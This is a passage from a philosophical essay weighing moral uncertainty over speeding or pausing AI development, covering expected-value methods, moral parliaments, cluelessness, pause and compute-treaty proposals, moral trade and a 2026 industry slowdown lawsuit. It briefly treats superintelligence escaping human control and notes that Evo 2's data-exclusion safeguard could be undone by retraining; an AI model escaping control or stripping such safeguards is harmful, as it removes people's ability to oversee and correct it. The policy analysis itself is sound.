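The most influential alternative treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella considers both how likely it is to rain and how bad it would be to get wet. Maximising expected choiceworthiness applies the same reasoning to moral views. (An option's choiceworthiness is the overall strength of the reasons for choosing it.) The donor multiplies the option's value on each view, v, by her credence in that view, p, and adds up the results:

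expected choiceworthiness = p<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + p<sub>3</sub>v<sub>3</sub>

She then picks the option with the highest total. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend this method at book length.

Delay scores 0.5 × (−10) + 0.3 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 500, or 3,095. Work against s-risks scores 1,300, relief 7.4 and hastening AI −3,195. She gives the person-affecting view the most credence, but it has almost no influence on the result. Even if she were 98% sure of it and gave the other two views 1% each, delay would still have the highest score, 95, although she would be 98% sure that it did harm.

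Greaves and Ord (2017) show in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* that this happens quite generally. One of their cases is a risky act that improves the lives of people alive today but makes extinction more likely, which is how many people see hastening AI. If the possible future population is large enough, the total view or a similar one determines the choice, however little credence it has. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who take this as a reason to reject the method.

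Critics call the problem fanaticism. Newberry and Ord describe a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. Someone who thought this theory was almost certainly false might still have to arrange her whole life around it. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises the method for this reason and proposes alternatives based on the theory of how to combine different people's interests.

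The calculation also needs a common scale. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) points out that if one theory's values are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second gets far too much weight. Two of the donor's views have a natural common scale. Greaves and Ord observe that the total view and a view that counts only existing people seem to agree about what is good for a person, and disagree only about which people count. A year of healthy life for a child now alive can therefore have the same value on both views, which is why relief scores 8 in both rows. This shared scale makes it hard to avoid the total view's dominance by declaring the two views incomparable.

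Nothing similar sets the scale of the suffering-focused row, because the dispute is about how much happiness it takes to outweigh pain. If the donor multiplied that row by anything above three, work against s-risks would rank above delay. A lexical view, on which no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering, cannot be put on this scale. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) defends the method only when all the views considered can share a scale.

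One response is to normalise the scores, so that the best option on each view counts as 1 and the worst as 0. Relief then scores 0.63, work against s-risks 0.62, hastening AI 0.50 and delay 0.35. The total view no longer dominates, and relief comes first largely because it is nearly the best option on the view with the most credence. Another version gives each view's scores the same variance (spread). Newberry and Ord report that this version is the most promising, and it ranks the four options in the same order here.

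However, an option's normalised score depends on which other options are included. Suppose somebody adds a fifth option, a ban on using AI in medicine, which is worth −90 on the person-affecting view and 0 on the other two. The ban stretches the person-affecting scale, so the differences between the original four options on that scale shrink. Work against s-risks now scores highest, at 0.82, and relief scores 0.67. It is hard to see why adding an option that nobody would choose should change what the donor does with her money.

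### A parliament of moral views

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggests a method that needs no common scale. The donor imagines a parliament with delegates for each moral view, in proportion to her credence in it. Here the person-affecting view has 50 delegates, the total view 30 and the suffering-focused view 20. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what the parliament decides. Under ordinary majority voting, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, which gives even a large party a reason to bargain with small ones. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, so the donor never has to act on an outlandish proposal that won by chance.

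If all the delegates voted for their first choice, they would expect a 50% chance of hastening AI, a 30% chance of delay and a 20% chance of work against s-risks. This prospect is worth −1,800 points on the total view and only 2 on the person-affecting view, where the chance of delay cancels most of the gain from speed. Both groups do better if they agree to vote for relief, which raises their expected scores to about 206 and 6.4. Relief then wins with 80 votes.

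Multiplying the total view's row by a million would make no difference, because its delegates would like and dislike the same deals as before and would still have 30 votes. They can win on the questions that matter most to them only by conceding others. In Bostrom's example, someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might give part of his income to research on existential risks and otherwise live completely selfishly.

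The method doesn't determine which deal the delegates would strike. If the total view's delegates offered to vote for work against s-risks instead of relief, and the person-affecting delegates still voted for relief, both groups would again do better than with no deal. But the two options would tie at 50 votes each. Newberry and Ord accept that the rules are incomplete, and think completing them may be about as hard as working out the ideal system of government.

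The majority preferences in a parliament can also form a cycle. Suppose the donor has equal credence in three views. The first ranks delay above relief and relief above s-risks, the second ranks relief above s-risks and s-risks above delay, and the third ranks s-risks above delay and delay above relief. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer delay to relief, two thirds prefer relief to s-risks, and two thirds prefer s-risks to delay. What she does depends on which pair of options the parliament votes on. She could avoid this by having the delegates bargain over all her life's decisions at once, but nobody could work out the result.

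### Dividing the money

She could also divide the budget among the views in proportion to her credence in each, and spend each share on the best option under that view. She would give $500,000 to hasten AI, $300,000 to delay it and $200,000 to work against s-risks. The shares again don't depend on the size of the stakes, so no view can take the whole budget just because its stakes are larger.

The first two grants work against each other. Putting $600,000 into relief, $200,000 into delay and $200,000 into work against s-risks would improve the outcome on every view. It would rise from 2 points to 2.8 on the person-affecting view, from −1,800 to about 2,200 on the total view, and from 650 to about 1,100 on the suffering-focused view. Dividing a budget works best when the options don't undo one another, as with AI safety and malaria nets, both of which the largest funders already support.

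A superintelligence can't be partly launched, but people with different views can compromise on the launch date. In an online discussion of his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom suggested that the person-affecting stance might be "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'". If so, the paper's launch dates are what this caucus would propose before negotiating. The other delegates could probably get a considerably later date with little loss to the caucus, because life expectancy in his model changes slowly around the best date.

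### Clueless about the long run

All these methods assume that the donor can fill in the table, but most of the large numbers in it concern effects that nobody can observe. In the 2016 paper "Cluelessness", the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two situations. If someone stops to give a stranger directions, the delay may change which children people conceive. That may cause or prevent the birth of a future tyrant, and there is no reason to expect one result more than the other. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks people can ignore it. In complex cluelessness, there are reasons on both sides and nobody knows how to weigh them. For example, saving children from malaria may increase the population, which may speed up economic growth but may also use up resources or destabilise governments.

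Greaves describes such a state of mind with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with invented figures. A donor can buy mosquito nets, worth 10 to a child who would otherwise get malaria, or grant a wish to a critically ill child, worth 1. People in the future gain 50 if the world's resources last and lose 100 if they run out. If she grants the wish, resources have a 30% chance of running out, so the expected value is 1 + 35 − 30, or 6. If she buys the nets, she can say only that the chance is between 30% and 80%, so the expected value could be anything from 15 to −60. Buying the nets is better only if the chance is below 36%, and she has no good way to tell whether it is.

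A pause in AI development may be a similar case. It might give researchers time to make AI safe, or give careless developers time to catch up. If the pause might lower the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points or raise it by two, effects on the far future dominate the calculation, but it remains unclear whether a pause would make them better or worse.

Perhaps most effects of an action fade over time. The extra people saved by bed nets would have descendants, but families, prices and governments would adjust, and the world of the year 3000 might be much the same either way. If so, it is correct to ignore those effects. But an effect may persist even if nobody can trace it. The most likely exceptions are events that lock in one kind of future, such as extinction or a superintelligence that enforces the same values for millions of years. People who argue over speeding up AI disagree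 about these events.

### Barnett's case for the near term

Barnett puts at least as much weight on the difficulty of predicting the far future as on his better-known argument that AIs might make as much use of the stars as humans would. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) points out that experts with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years, and concludes that claims about billions of years are not credible. But he thinks the benefits of AI to people now alive, such as better medicine and greater prosperity, are predictable enough to guide policy. In his view, anyone who wants a delay for the sake of the far future would have to show that it would do more than postpone an inevitable transition to AI control, and that the improvement would last.

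Barnett's scepticism about billion-year forecasts is reasonable, but it isn't a reason to ignore the risk that AI kills everyone, which would be a near-term effect if it happened in 2035. Bostrom's timing model leaves out the far future, and the best choice in it is still often to wait several years if the risk is high. Barnett favours speed largely because he thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. Those are claims about the next few decades, so people can reject them and still share his scepticism about long-range forecasts.

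In the discussion under the essay, Charlie Guthmann objected that Barnett can't claim to be clueless about the harms and then assume that the benefits are guaranteed, and gave the slow development of new drugs as an example. Another reader, Vasco Grilo, broadly agreed with Barnett but suggested that the future becomes harder to predict as growth speeds up. If the economy grew ten times as fast, forecasts that now reach a few decades ahead might reach only a few years. That is also a problem for Barnett, because a cure for ageing that reached patients fifteen years after the launch would also be too far off to forecast.

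The most basic objection, from a commenter called Denkenberger, is that ignorance about the long run doesn't make its expected value zero. Barnett had argued that preventing an AI takeover would probably only postpone the loss of human control. Denkenberger replied that this argument works only if the loss is certain. Even with a one-in-a-billion chance that human control would last, the stakes would be astronomical if a human future would be significantly better. If there are 10<sup>30</sup> possible future lives, a billionth of them is 10<sup>21</sup> lives.

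Denkenberger is right that the expected value is zero only if the possible gains and losses balance exactly, and not knowing which is larger is no evidence that they are equal. But the same point is also a problem for people who want a delay. If they can't tell whether a pause makes a good future more or less likely, multiplying by 10<sup>30</sup> gives them an enormous number that might be positive or negative.

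### Unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks people are in this position whenever they make a choice for the good of the whole world. Ordinary expected value requires a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. DiGiovanni argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) that no such list exists. Some outcomes have not occurred to anyone, and people can imagine others, such as "misaligned AIs take over", only in vague terms that cover many very different futures.

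*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) argues that impartial altruism never favours one action over another. To prefer an action on impartial grounds, a person needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the consequences, would find it better. The paper claims that everyone understands the consequences of any two actions too vaguely to have such a reason, or any reason to think the actions equally good. People can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion, so DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

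Some critics reply that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out, since nobody knows which are greater. DiGiovanni answers that this symmetry would break if a donor discovered an unexpected way for a pause to backfire, because she would also have to revise her guess about the effects she still hadn't thought of. This isn't decisive, because it can be reasonable to give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads even though seeing it land will change that estimate. But we have a reason to expect a fair coin to land heads half the time, and nobody has a similar reason to expect the unknown effects of a pause to cancel out.

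The argument may also apply too widely, since every decision, even fitting a smoke alarm, has consequences that nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni answers that people can trust their judgement when they understand how something works and have seen it succeed many times in similar circumstances. Smoke alarms meet both conditions, whereas attempts to steer a civilisation after superintelligence meet neither. People who try to improve the far future have also repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions. Yudkowsky, for example, went from urging everyone to hurry to urging everyone to stop. Still, the difference between the two cases is one of degree, and a question such as whether testing a model for dangerous behaviour makes a disaster less likely this decade lies somewhere in between.

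In August 2026 an online forum held a competition for the best criticism of the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it drew 76 essays. The judges did not award the largest prize, worth up to $50,000, because none of the essays had significantly changed their minds. (One of the judges was DiGiovanni, and another was Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote the bracketing paper.)

Elliott Thornley won first place by showing that even a clueless person can rule some actions out. Suppose one policy is worth 10 if pauses work and −10 if they backfire, another is worth the reverse, and a third is worth −1 either way. Neither of the first two is better than the third in both cases. But tossing a coin to choose between them has an expected value of 0 whether pauses work or backfire, so choosing the third is a mistake. Clifton liked the argument but thought it gave little support to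 the actions it didn't rule out. For example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice under one reasonable set of probabilities but terrible under another, where leaving to campaign for a pause would be better.

Vinding, who shared second place, proposed degrees of preference instead of a simple yes or no. One of his measures takes the midpoint of each option's range of expected values and divides the difference between the midpoints by half the combined width of the ranges. In the example of the nets and the wish, it favours the wish by 0.76. If the chance of running out of resources were at most 40%, instead of 80%, it would favour the nets by 0.2. The result depends on where the range ends, which a clueless person finds hard to say. Clifton made a similar objection.

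### Setting aside the unknown

Kollin and colleagues think people should ignore, or "bracket", the consequences they are clueless about and act on the rest. In their example, a donor choosing between buying nets and funding a wish can't tell which is better for people in the future, so she ignores the effects on them. That leaves 10 points for the nets and 1 for the wish, so she buys the nets.

The paper describes two versions of bracketing. Bottom-up bracketing considers people one at a time, sets aside everyone for whom the better option is unclear, and adds up the effects on the rest. Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups of people for whom the better option is clear overall. The paper favours the top-down version because bottom-up bracketing can recommend an option that has a worse total in every possible case. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), an anonymous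 prize-winner, defends the bottom-up version on the grounds that reasons to help come from individual people. If one person has a complaint against an option and nobody else has a clear complaint either way, it seems wrong to overrule that person for the sake of the total.

Both versions can produce circular preferences, so a person might make a series of choices that leaves her worse off. Kollin and colleagues respond by having her consider the whole series in advance. DiGiovanni, though a co-author, doubts that the best versions will give much guidance in practice, because even giving out mosquito nets is probably good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

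Bracketing generally favours helping people soon, since their interests are easier to judge. In an online discussion of *Bracketing Cluelessness*, one contributor expected that, with the far future set aside, it would be hard to show that work on AI risk does more good per dollar than the best work for animals. Most of the case for work against s-risks would also disappear, which is striking because three of the paper's four authors were at the Center on Long-Term Risk. But bracketing doesn't straightforwardly favour speed, because everyone now alive has an interest in not dying in a catastrophe. If safety research clearly lowers that risk, its benefit to them still counts.

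Longtermists reply that they are less clueless than this suggests. Greaves and William MacAskill have argued that no reasonable range of probabilities includes one on which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues find this overconfident, because attempts to prevent disasters can cause them. Research on dangerous viruses might help someone make a weapon, and cuts in nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence. These examples show that such work can do harm, but people may sometimes be able to tell when it will. They can judge a particular experiment on a particular virus better than "reducing existential risk" in general.

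A donor can apply the same idea to moral views, as Kollin and colleagues suggest and DiGiovanni proposes in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025). If she is clueless about what would be best on the total view, she can leave its seats in her moral parliament empty. The suffering-focused delegates would have no clear opinion about s-risks either, so they would presumably vote for relief. Her decision would then depend mainly on whether she could predict how faster AI would affect people alive today well enough to prefer it to mosquito nets.

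### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

Even someone who could estimate every probability might refuse to base the choice on the smallest ones. With $1 million, the donor could save about 220 children from malaria. If the same money had a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing 10<sup>30</sup> future lives, it would save 10<sup>18</sup> lives on average. If it had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing the misery of 1% of the 10<sup>23</sup> people in a settled supercluster, it would spare a billion people on average. Both averages far exceed 220, even though either gamble would almost certainly achieve nothing. Anyone who rejects the argument for securing future lives because the probability is absurdly small should reject the argument for preventing misery for the same reason. The same objection applies to arguments for speed that depend on a very small chance of an enormously long life.

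Rejecting such gambles is harder than it looks. Suppose someone has a plan that is certain to save one life, and is offered a series of trades, each of which saves ten times as many people but makes success 1% less likely than before. Each trade looks excellent, but after 2,000 of them the chance of saving anyone is about one in 500 million. Newberry and Ord cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that there are only three ways to respond, all unattractive. Someone who makes every trade and is happy with the outcome is reckless. Someone who stops at some point is timid, because she turns down a tenfold gain to avoid a tiny drop in probability. Someone who makes every trade but would rather have the original plan has circular preferences.

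Treating any probability below, say, one in a million as zero is the obvious rule, but it can lead a group to pass up a large benefit. Suppose that 10,000 donors can each lower the risk of extinction by one in ten million. Together they would lower it by 0.1 percentage points, which would save eight million lives on average, but under this rule none of them would donate. Kollin and colleagues note that such rules can also lead to circular preferences, or to choosing an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse.

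It makes more sense to ask where the small number comes from. The donors' effect is small because each of them does a small part of something that works, just as one vote rarely decides an election. If the one-in-a-trillion figure is only a guess, the true effect could just as easily be harmful. Most people who work on AI safety think the risk of catastrophe is at least a few per cent, so they need evidence that their work reduces it. The objection applies more strongly to work against s-risks, because the terrible outcome may be very unlikely and the chance of preventing it very small, and nobody has good estimates of either.

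### What can't be undone

A government that has paused AI development can usually end the pause, but nobody can recall a superintelligence that has escaped human control. Even people who are unsure about everything else therefore have a reason to delay, provided they can learn something in the meantime and act on it.

Suppose that a launch today carries a risk of either 5% or 95%, that both are equally likely, and that a year of testing would show which is correct. If developers launch now, a person alive today has about a 50% chance of living to enjoy the result. If they wait a year and the risk turns out to be 5%, her chance is 94%, because she might die in the meantime. If the risk turns out to be 95% but ten more years of work would lower it to 5%, her chance is still about 87%. Waiting therefore gives her a 91% chance on average. But waiting helps her only if the test results might change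 what developers do. If they could never lower the 95% risk and would launch anyway, waiting would leave her with slightly less than a 50% chance.

Waiting could also help with uncertainty about values, because it would give people more time to find out which digital minds can suffer, or to change their opinion about whether to fill the galaxy with people. Once probes have left for other stars, later generations can't call them back, which supports the temporary ban on space settlement that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest.

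Delay has irreversible effects too. On a person-affecting view, each death during a pause is as permanent a loss as a death in an AI catastrophe. A careful developer that stops may lose its lead for good, and rules introduced for a year may last for decades. Barnett adds that enforcing caution across a society requires coercion, and he would rather start from a presumption of liberty.

If a pause turns out to be a mistake, the survivors can end it, though they can't help those who died in the meantime. If a launch kills everyone, nobody is left to correct the mistake, and if it locks in a cruel regime, those who want to correct it may never have the power. This difference justifies requiring stronger evidence for a launch than for another year of waiting, but it doesn't justify waiting forever. People could make the same argument every year, and a year's delay lets just as many people die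 even if developers learn nothing from it.

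## Can one policy serve both priorities?

Someone with a terminal illness and someone who fears extinction can both welcome AI that designs better drugs, provided that it doesn't also bring a dangerous superintelligence closer. Most proposed compromises are attempts to find overlaps like this one, though all of them have drawbacks for someone.

### Faster medicine, slower general AI

Differential progress means speeding up the technologies and knowledge that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002, in "Existential Risks", as "differential technological development". He thought that people probably couldn't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that they could influence the order in which technologies arrived. Vaccines and sensors, for example, should come before new biological weapons.

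Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended this from technology to ideas in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012). They wanted work on AI safety, including its philosophical problems, to advance faster than work on making AI more capable. Tomasik adopts their idea in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, but would replace the word "risk" with "suffering". In his version, research into which programs can feel pain should presumably come before the technology to run billions of them.

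In medicine, differential progress would mean speeding up specialised systems such as AlphaFold while slowing down general ones that can plan, write software and improve other AIs. Sick people would get some help during the wait, so waiting would do less harm. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, if the risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year, halving the death rate would lengthen the best wait from 9.4 years to 15.3 and lower the risk at launch from 19% to 10%.

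People who want speed would give up an early cure for ageing if only general systems can find one. People who want safety would have to accept faster progress in tools that others can misuse, since a system that designs helpful proteins can presumably also help design harmful ones. Farm animals might gain nothing, because the software that lets one worker look after more pigs is also specialised.

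Matthew Barnett thinks this division won't work. He expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general agents that can replace workers in many jobs, because new treatments need factories, suppliers and hospitals as well as discoveries. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners also needed other industries, such as plants that liquefy helium on a large scale. In his view, general agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful, so removing the danger would also remove some of the benefit.

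Claude is the best current example supporting his argument. The Claude models that design proteins for drug research have also helped Anthropic speed up its own AI development. Scientists use general systems alongside specialised ones, so slowing the general ones would hold back some medical research.

Other cases suggest that developers can separate beneficial capabilities from dangerous ones. Researchers found the psoriasis drug zasocitinib with physics simulations that would not help anyone take over a company. Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute released in 2025, is poor at modelling viruses that infect humans because its developers left those viruses' genomes out of its training data. It is still useful for studying human genes. The model is public, so someone with the right data could undo this safeguard by training the missing knowledge back in, but the safeguard hindered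 biologists fairly little.

Barnett is right about economic growth and less clearly right about medicine. An agent that can do most jobs has to be general and able to act by itself, but a system that predicts whether a molecule will damage the liver doesn't have to be either. Most of the wait for a new drug comes from trials, and drugs developed by a general agent would have to go through them too. Even with a general model like Claude, some of the danger depends on how people use it. Anthropic could rent its models to biologists and prevent their use in AI research, but it has little reason to do so while its rivals use their own models to catch up.

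To enforce the division, a government would need a limit that inspectors could check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes limiting the computation used to train a model. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. People could keep using existing AI. AlphaFold 2 took roughly 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations to train, so it would have needed no approval. Evo 2 took about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so it would have been banned, even though it is very unlikely to seize power. A limit on computation therefore separates medical from general AI only roughly.

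Governments and donors can speed up the safer technologies without a treaty by paying for laboratories, trials and safety research, and both priorities benefit. Slowing the dangerous technologies is much harder. Tomasik warns that if most of society slowed down to think while the people chasing breakthroughs carried on, the result could be worse than if nobody had slowed down, because the more thoughtful people would be less likely to make the breakthroughs first.

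### A pause before launch

Bostrom's compromise is to build a superintelligence quickly and then pause before launching it, because he expects researchers to learn most from the finished system. People who want speed would have to accept the deaths that occur during the pause, while those who want safety would have to accept reaching the most dangerous moment quickly in return for a pause that might never happen.

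In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers who could impose a pause in AI development. The leading company could pause for the few months that it is ahead. He finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new bureaucracy and ends automatically when a rival catches up. If the case for caution were very strong, the rival might agree to pause too.

A government could impose a longer pause on every company in its territory. It could also allow a launch only once a system met certain safety standards. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory, though officials would struggle to write the standards precisely enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple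 of years before a developer in another country caught up. In one of Bostrom's main scenarios, the best pause was 1.3 years. If these estimates are right, the United States couldn't sustain a pause that long alone, but it just about could with China.

Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both governments might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle. Scher and colleagues describe a much more thorough system. Frontier AI needs thousands of expensive chips made by a few manufacturers, so governments could track new chips and search for existing ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Member countries would impose sanctions on those that refused to join, and might disrupt their AI projects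 if necessary.

The two proposals differ on when to stop. Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, and they think it might have to last for decades. They warn that a halt gets harder to enforce over time, as chips spread and AI improves itself faster. So governments may be least able to enforce a pause when researchers would learn the most from it. AI already does much to speed up its own development, so anyone who prefers the earlier halt has little time left to arrange it.

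Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggest first building an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring that would make a halt possible. (Peter Barnett, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is not Matthew Barnett.) They favour using it eventually, but argue that even people who doubt the danger should want humanity to be able to stop. This is probably the most promising version of the compromise, because development could continue until there was stronger evidence of danger, and the means of stopping it would already exist.

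But the off switch would have drawbacks even if nobody used it. Companies would have to admit inspectors, who might leak secrets, and a government that could shut down any data centre might use that power for other purposes. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war as low under a halt, but the risk of permanently locking in a bad regime as medium. People who worry about s-risks should care most about that last rating. They would still have little reason to prefer the alternatives, because Barnett and Scher rate this risk as medium under light regulation too, and as high if the United States races to dominate AI.

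### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, if governments pause too early, people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse another one when it would help. If campaigners demand a pause but don't get one, and no disaster follows, the public may stop believing warnings about AI.

A pause can also fail to stop development, which may move to less scrupulous countries or continue in secret. Governments that signed an agreement may cheat or accuse one another of cheating. An exemption for national security would be especially dangerous, because it would move the work from civilian laboratories to military ones. Bostrom expects this shift to increase the emphasis on destructive uses and reduce democratic oversight, and he thinks it might make a coup easier. For people who put suffering first, a pause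 that fails in this way might be worse than no pause, since conflict and cruel governments are among the most likely causes of s-risks.

Another danger is an "overhang". If chips and algorithms keep improving while developers can't train large models, the first models after the pause will be suddenly much more capable than those before it. Suppose the amount of effective training a given sum of money buys triples each year. After a four-year pause it would buy 81 times as much, and nobody would have been able to learn from the models in between. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on algorithms as well as chips. That would require the authorities to watch researchers as well as data centres. Bostrom also fears that the system for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism.

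Finally, a pause may never end. Bostrom compares a society facing a launch to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water, but not just yet. People might postpone the launch each time the date arrived. This could happen even if everyone were consistent, because the people in charge would usually be neither very old nor very sick and would prefer to wait a few decades, and their successors would have the same preference. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless one country or international body controlled the timing.

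A permanent ban would be a disaster for anyone who hopes to live until ageing is cured. Many longtermists who want a pause would also oppose a permanent ban, because it could count as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived. An absolute negative utilitarian might be content with it, provided that life on Earth didn't get worse. People who campaign together for a pause may therefore disagree about when it should end.

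Bostrom gives no probabilities, and no real pause could go wrong in all of these ways. A badly enforced pause is likely to leak but unlikely to last forever, and a tightly enforced one is the reverse. An expiry date wouldn't stop leaks, but it would help prevent a permanent pause, particularly if governments could renew the pause only by showing that the previous year had made AI safer. Even failed campaigns for a pause can do some good, for instance if politicians fund safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

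### Bargains between people who disagree

People who can't agree on a policy may still be able to trade. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as any trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In Ord's example, Victoria is a vegetarian who gives little to the poor, while Paul gives them a tenth of his income but eats meat. He agrees to become a vegetarian if she gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each thinks the deal improves the world, although neither has changed the other's mind.

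Tomasik (2011) proposes something similar for the far future in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*. He expects space settlement to increase suffering, but thinks people who share his values should let others pursue it in exchange for stronger safeguards. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a race to build the first general AI between people who want to preserve wild nature as it is and people who want to end the suffering in it. If the odds are even and the winner takes everything, each side can expect 50 points out of 100. If the second group instead agreed to remove only 60% of the suffering animals, starting with insects that the first group hardly cares about, he calculates that each side might get 60 points for certain.

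People who want superintelligence soon could make a similar deal with people who fear the suffering it might cause. Suppose the first group wants an advanced civilisation that spreads through space, and the second has a 10% chance of preventing it. The first group could offer to adopt safeguards if the second stopped trying to prevent the civilisation. In one of Tomasik's examples, companies might have to convince an ethics committee that they clearly needed a training method that hurt robots before using it. Developers could also ban cruel simulations and design AIs that resist extortion. Suppose the safeguards reduce what the civilisation could achieve by 2% and its suffering by 60%.

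| Outcome | Value to speed advocates | Value to suffering reducers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed advocates win, no safeguards | 100 | 0 |
| Suffering reducers win | 0 | 100 |
| Average if they fight | 90 | 10 |
| The bargain | 98 | 60 |

If c is the share of value that the safeguards cost, q the chance of successful obstruction and s the share of suffering that the safeguards remove, both sides gain when

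c < q < s.

This also shows how little bargaining power a small group has. If the suffering reducers had only a 1% chance of success, the speed advocates could expect 99 points from ignoring them but only 98 from a compromise that gave up 2. Tomasik accepts that bargains depend on power. In practice the suffering reducers' prospects are less bleak, because most people who want superintelligence soon also dislike torture and might adopt safeguards that require little sacrifice without getting anything in return.

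The bargain would be hard to enforce, because nobody could easily check what happens inside a distant data centre for the next thousand years. Ord suggests regular checks, or having each side deposit money that it would lose by breaking its promise. Neither would restrain someone who controlled a superintelligence and no longer needed the money or the other side's goodwill. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that superintelligence might make unbreakable contracts possible, but the safeguards would have to be in place before then.

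Each side also has to believe that the other would have acted differently without the deal, which Ord calls counterfactual trust. Paul needs to know that Victoria wasn't about to start giving to the poor anyway. This is a particular problem for suffering reducers, because their leading writers already say that nobody should sabotage other people's efforts to bring about a good future. A promise not to do so would therefore offer speed advocates nothing new. Suffering reducers would do better to offer something they aren't already doing, such as help with research on AI conflict, which speed advocates also have reason to want.

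A group that obstructed AI only to get something in return for stopping would be making a threat, not a trade. Forethought warns that threats could ruin a future in which many groups bargain. For example, someone indifferent to animals might threaten to mistreat many of them unless a rival who cares about them hands over resources. On views that give suffering more weight than happiness, even a few such threats, if carried out, could outweigh most of the good in the future. People who prioritize reducing suffering therefore have a special interest in bargaining, and the most to lose if it goes wrong.

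Two groups can compromise more easily when the same resources can satisfy both. If each wants every galaxy for a different purpose, they can do little better than divide them. But if one group wants people to be blissful and the other wants them to be wise, a single civilisation can often give both groups what they want. A compromise between hastening a beneficial singularity and reducing suffering looks fairly promising in this respect, because a happy civilisation doesn't usually need anyone to be in agony.

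Smaller trades would be easier to keep. Suppose one group plans to spend $1 million on advertisements for faster AI and another plans to spend the same on advertisements for a pause. If the campaigns would cancel out, both groups could give the money to malaria charities instead, and at $4,500 a life they would save about 440 people. Ord shows that the groups needn't agree on whose campaign is better. If each thinks its own advertisements are twice as effective as the other's, it should accept the trade if a dollar for malaria does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for its own campaign. Someone who thinks the campaign affects 10<sup>30</sup> future lives would refuse, but someone who cares mainly about people alive today might accept.

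In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to match donations to the Democrats and Republicans in this way and send the money to charity. It closed before any trades took place, apparently because of unresolved questions about election law. Public opinion may be less of an obstacle than the law. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, ran two survey experiments with a combined 4,300 Americans before the 2024 election, and large majorities were open to trades over party politics and abortion. Their main practical worry was that the other side would cheat. People with stronger views were less willing to trade. That is a bad sign for trades over AI, because the people who would have to negotiate them are mostly those who feel most strongly about it.

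### The public argument in 2026

AI companies are now discussing a deal of their own. In September, Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both said that AI development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. Amodei also wanted the US government to waive antitrust law so that companies could coordinate their pace, since the law generally forbids competitors to agree on limiting what they produce. Constantin adds that companies have nobody to ask for such a waiver in Europe.

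The main reason for this slowdown is survival and control, though avoiding a catastrophe would also benefit most people alive today. It is also meant to solve the problem with Bostrom's company pause, which is that a leader who stops alone is soon overtaken. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. The complaint quotes both men's remarks about the waiver, as Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs pay for AI subscriptions and say that slower progress could harm them as customers. Their argument resembles the one that delay deprives people of longer lives, but the loss they claim is the more modest one of better products.

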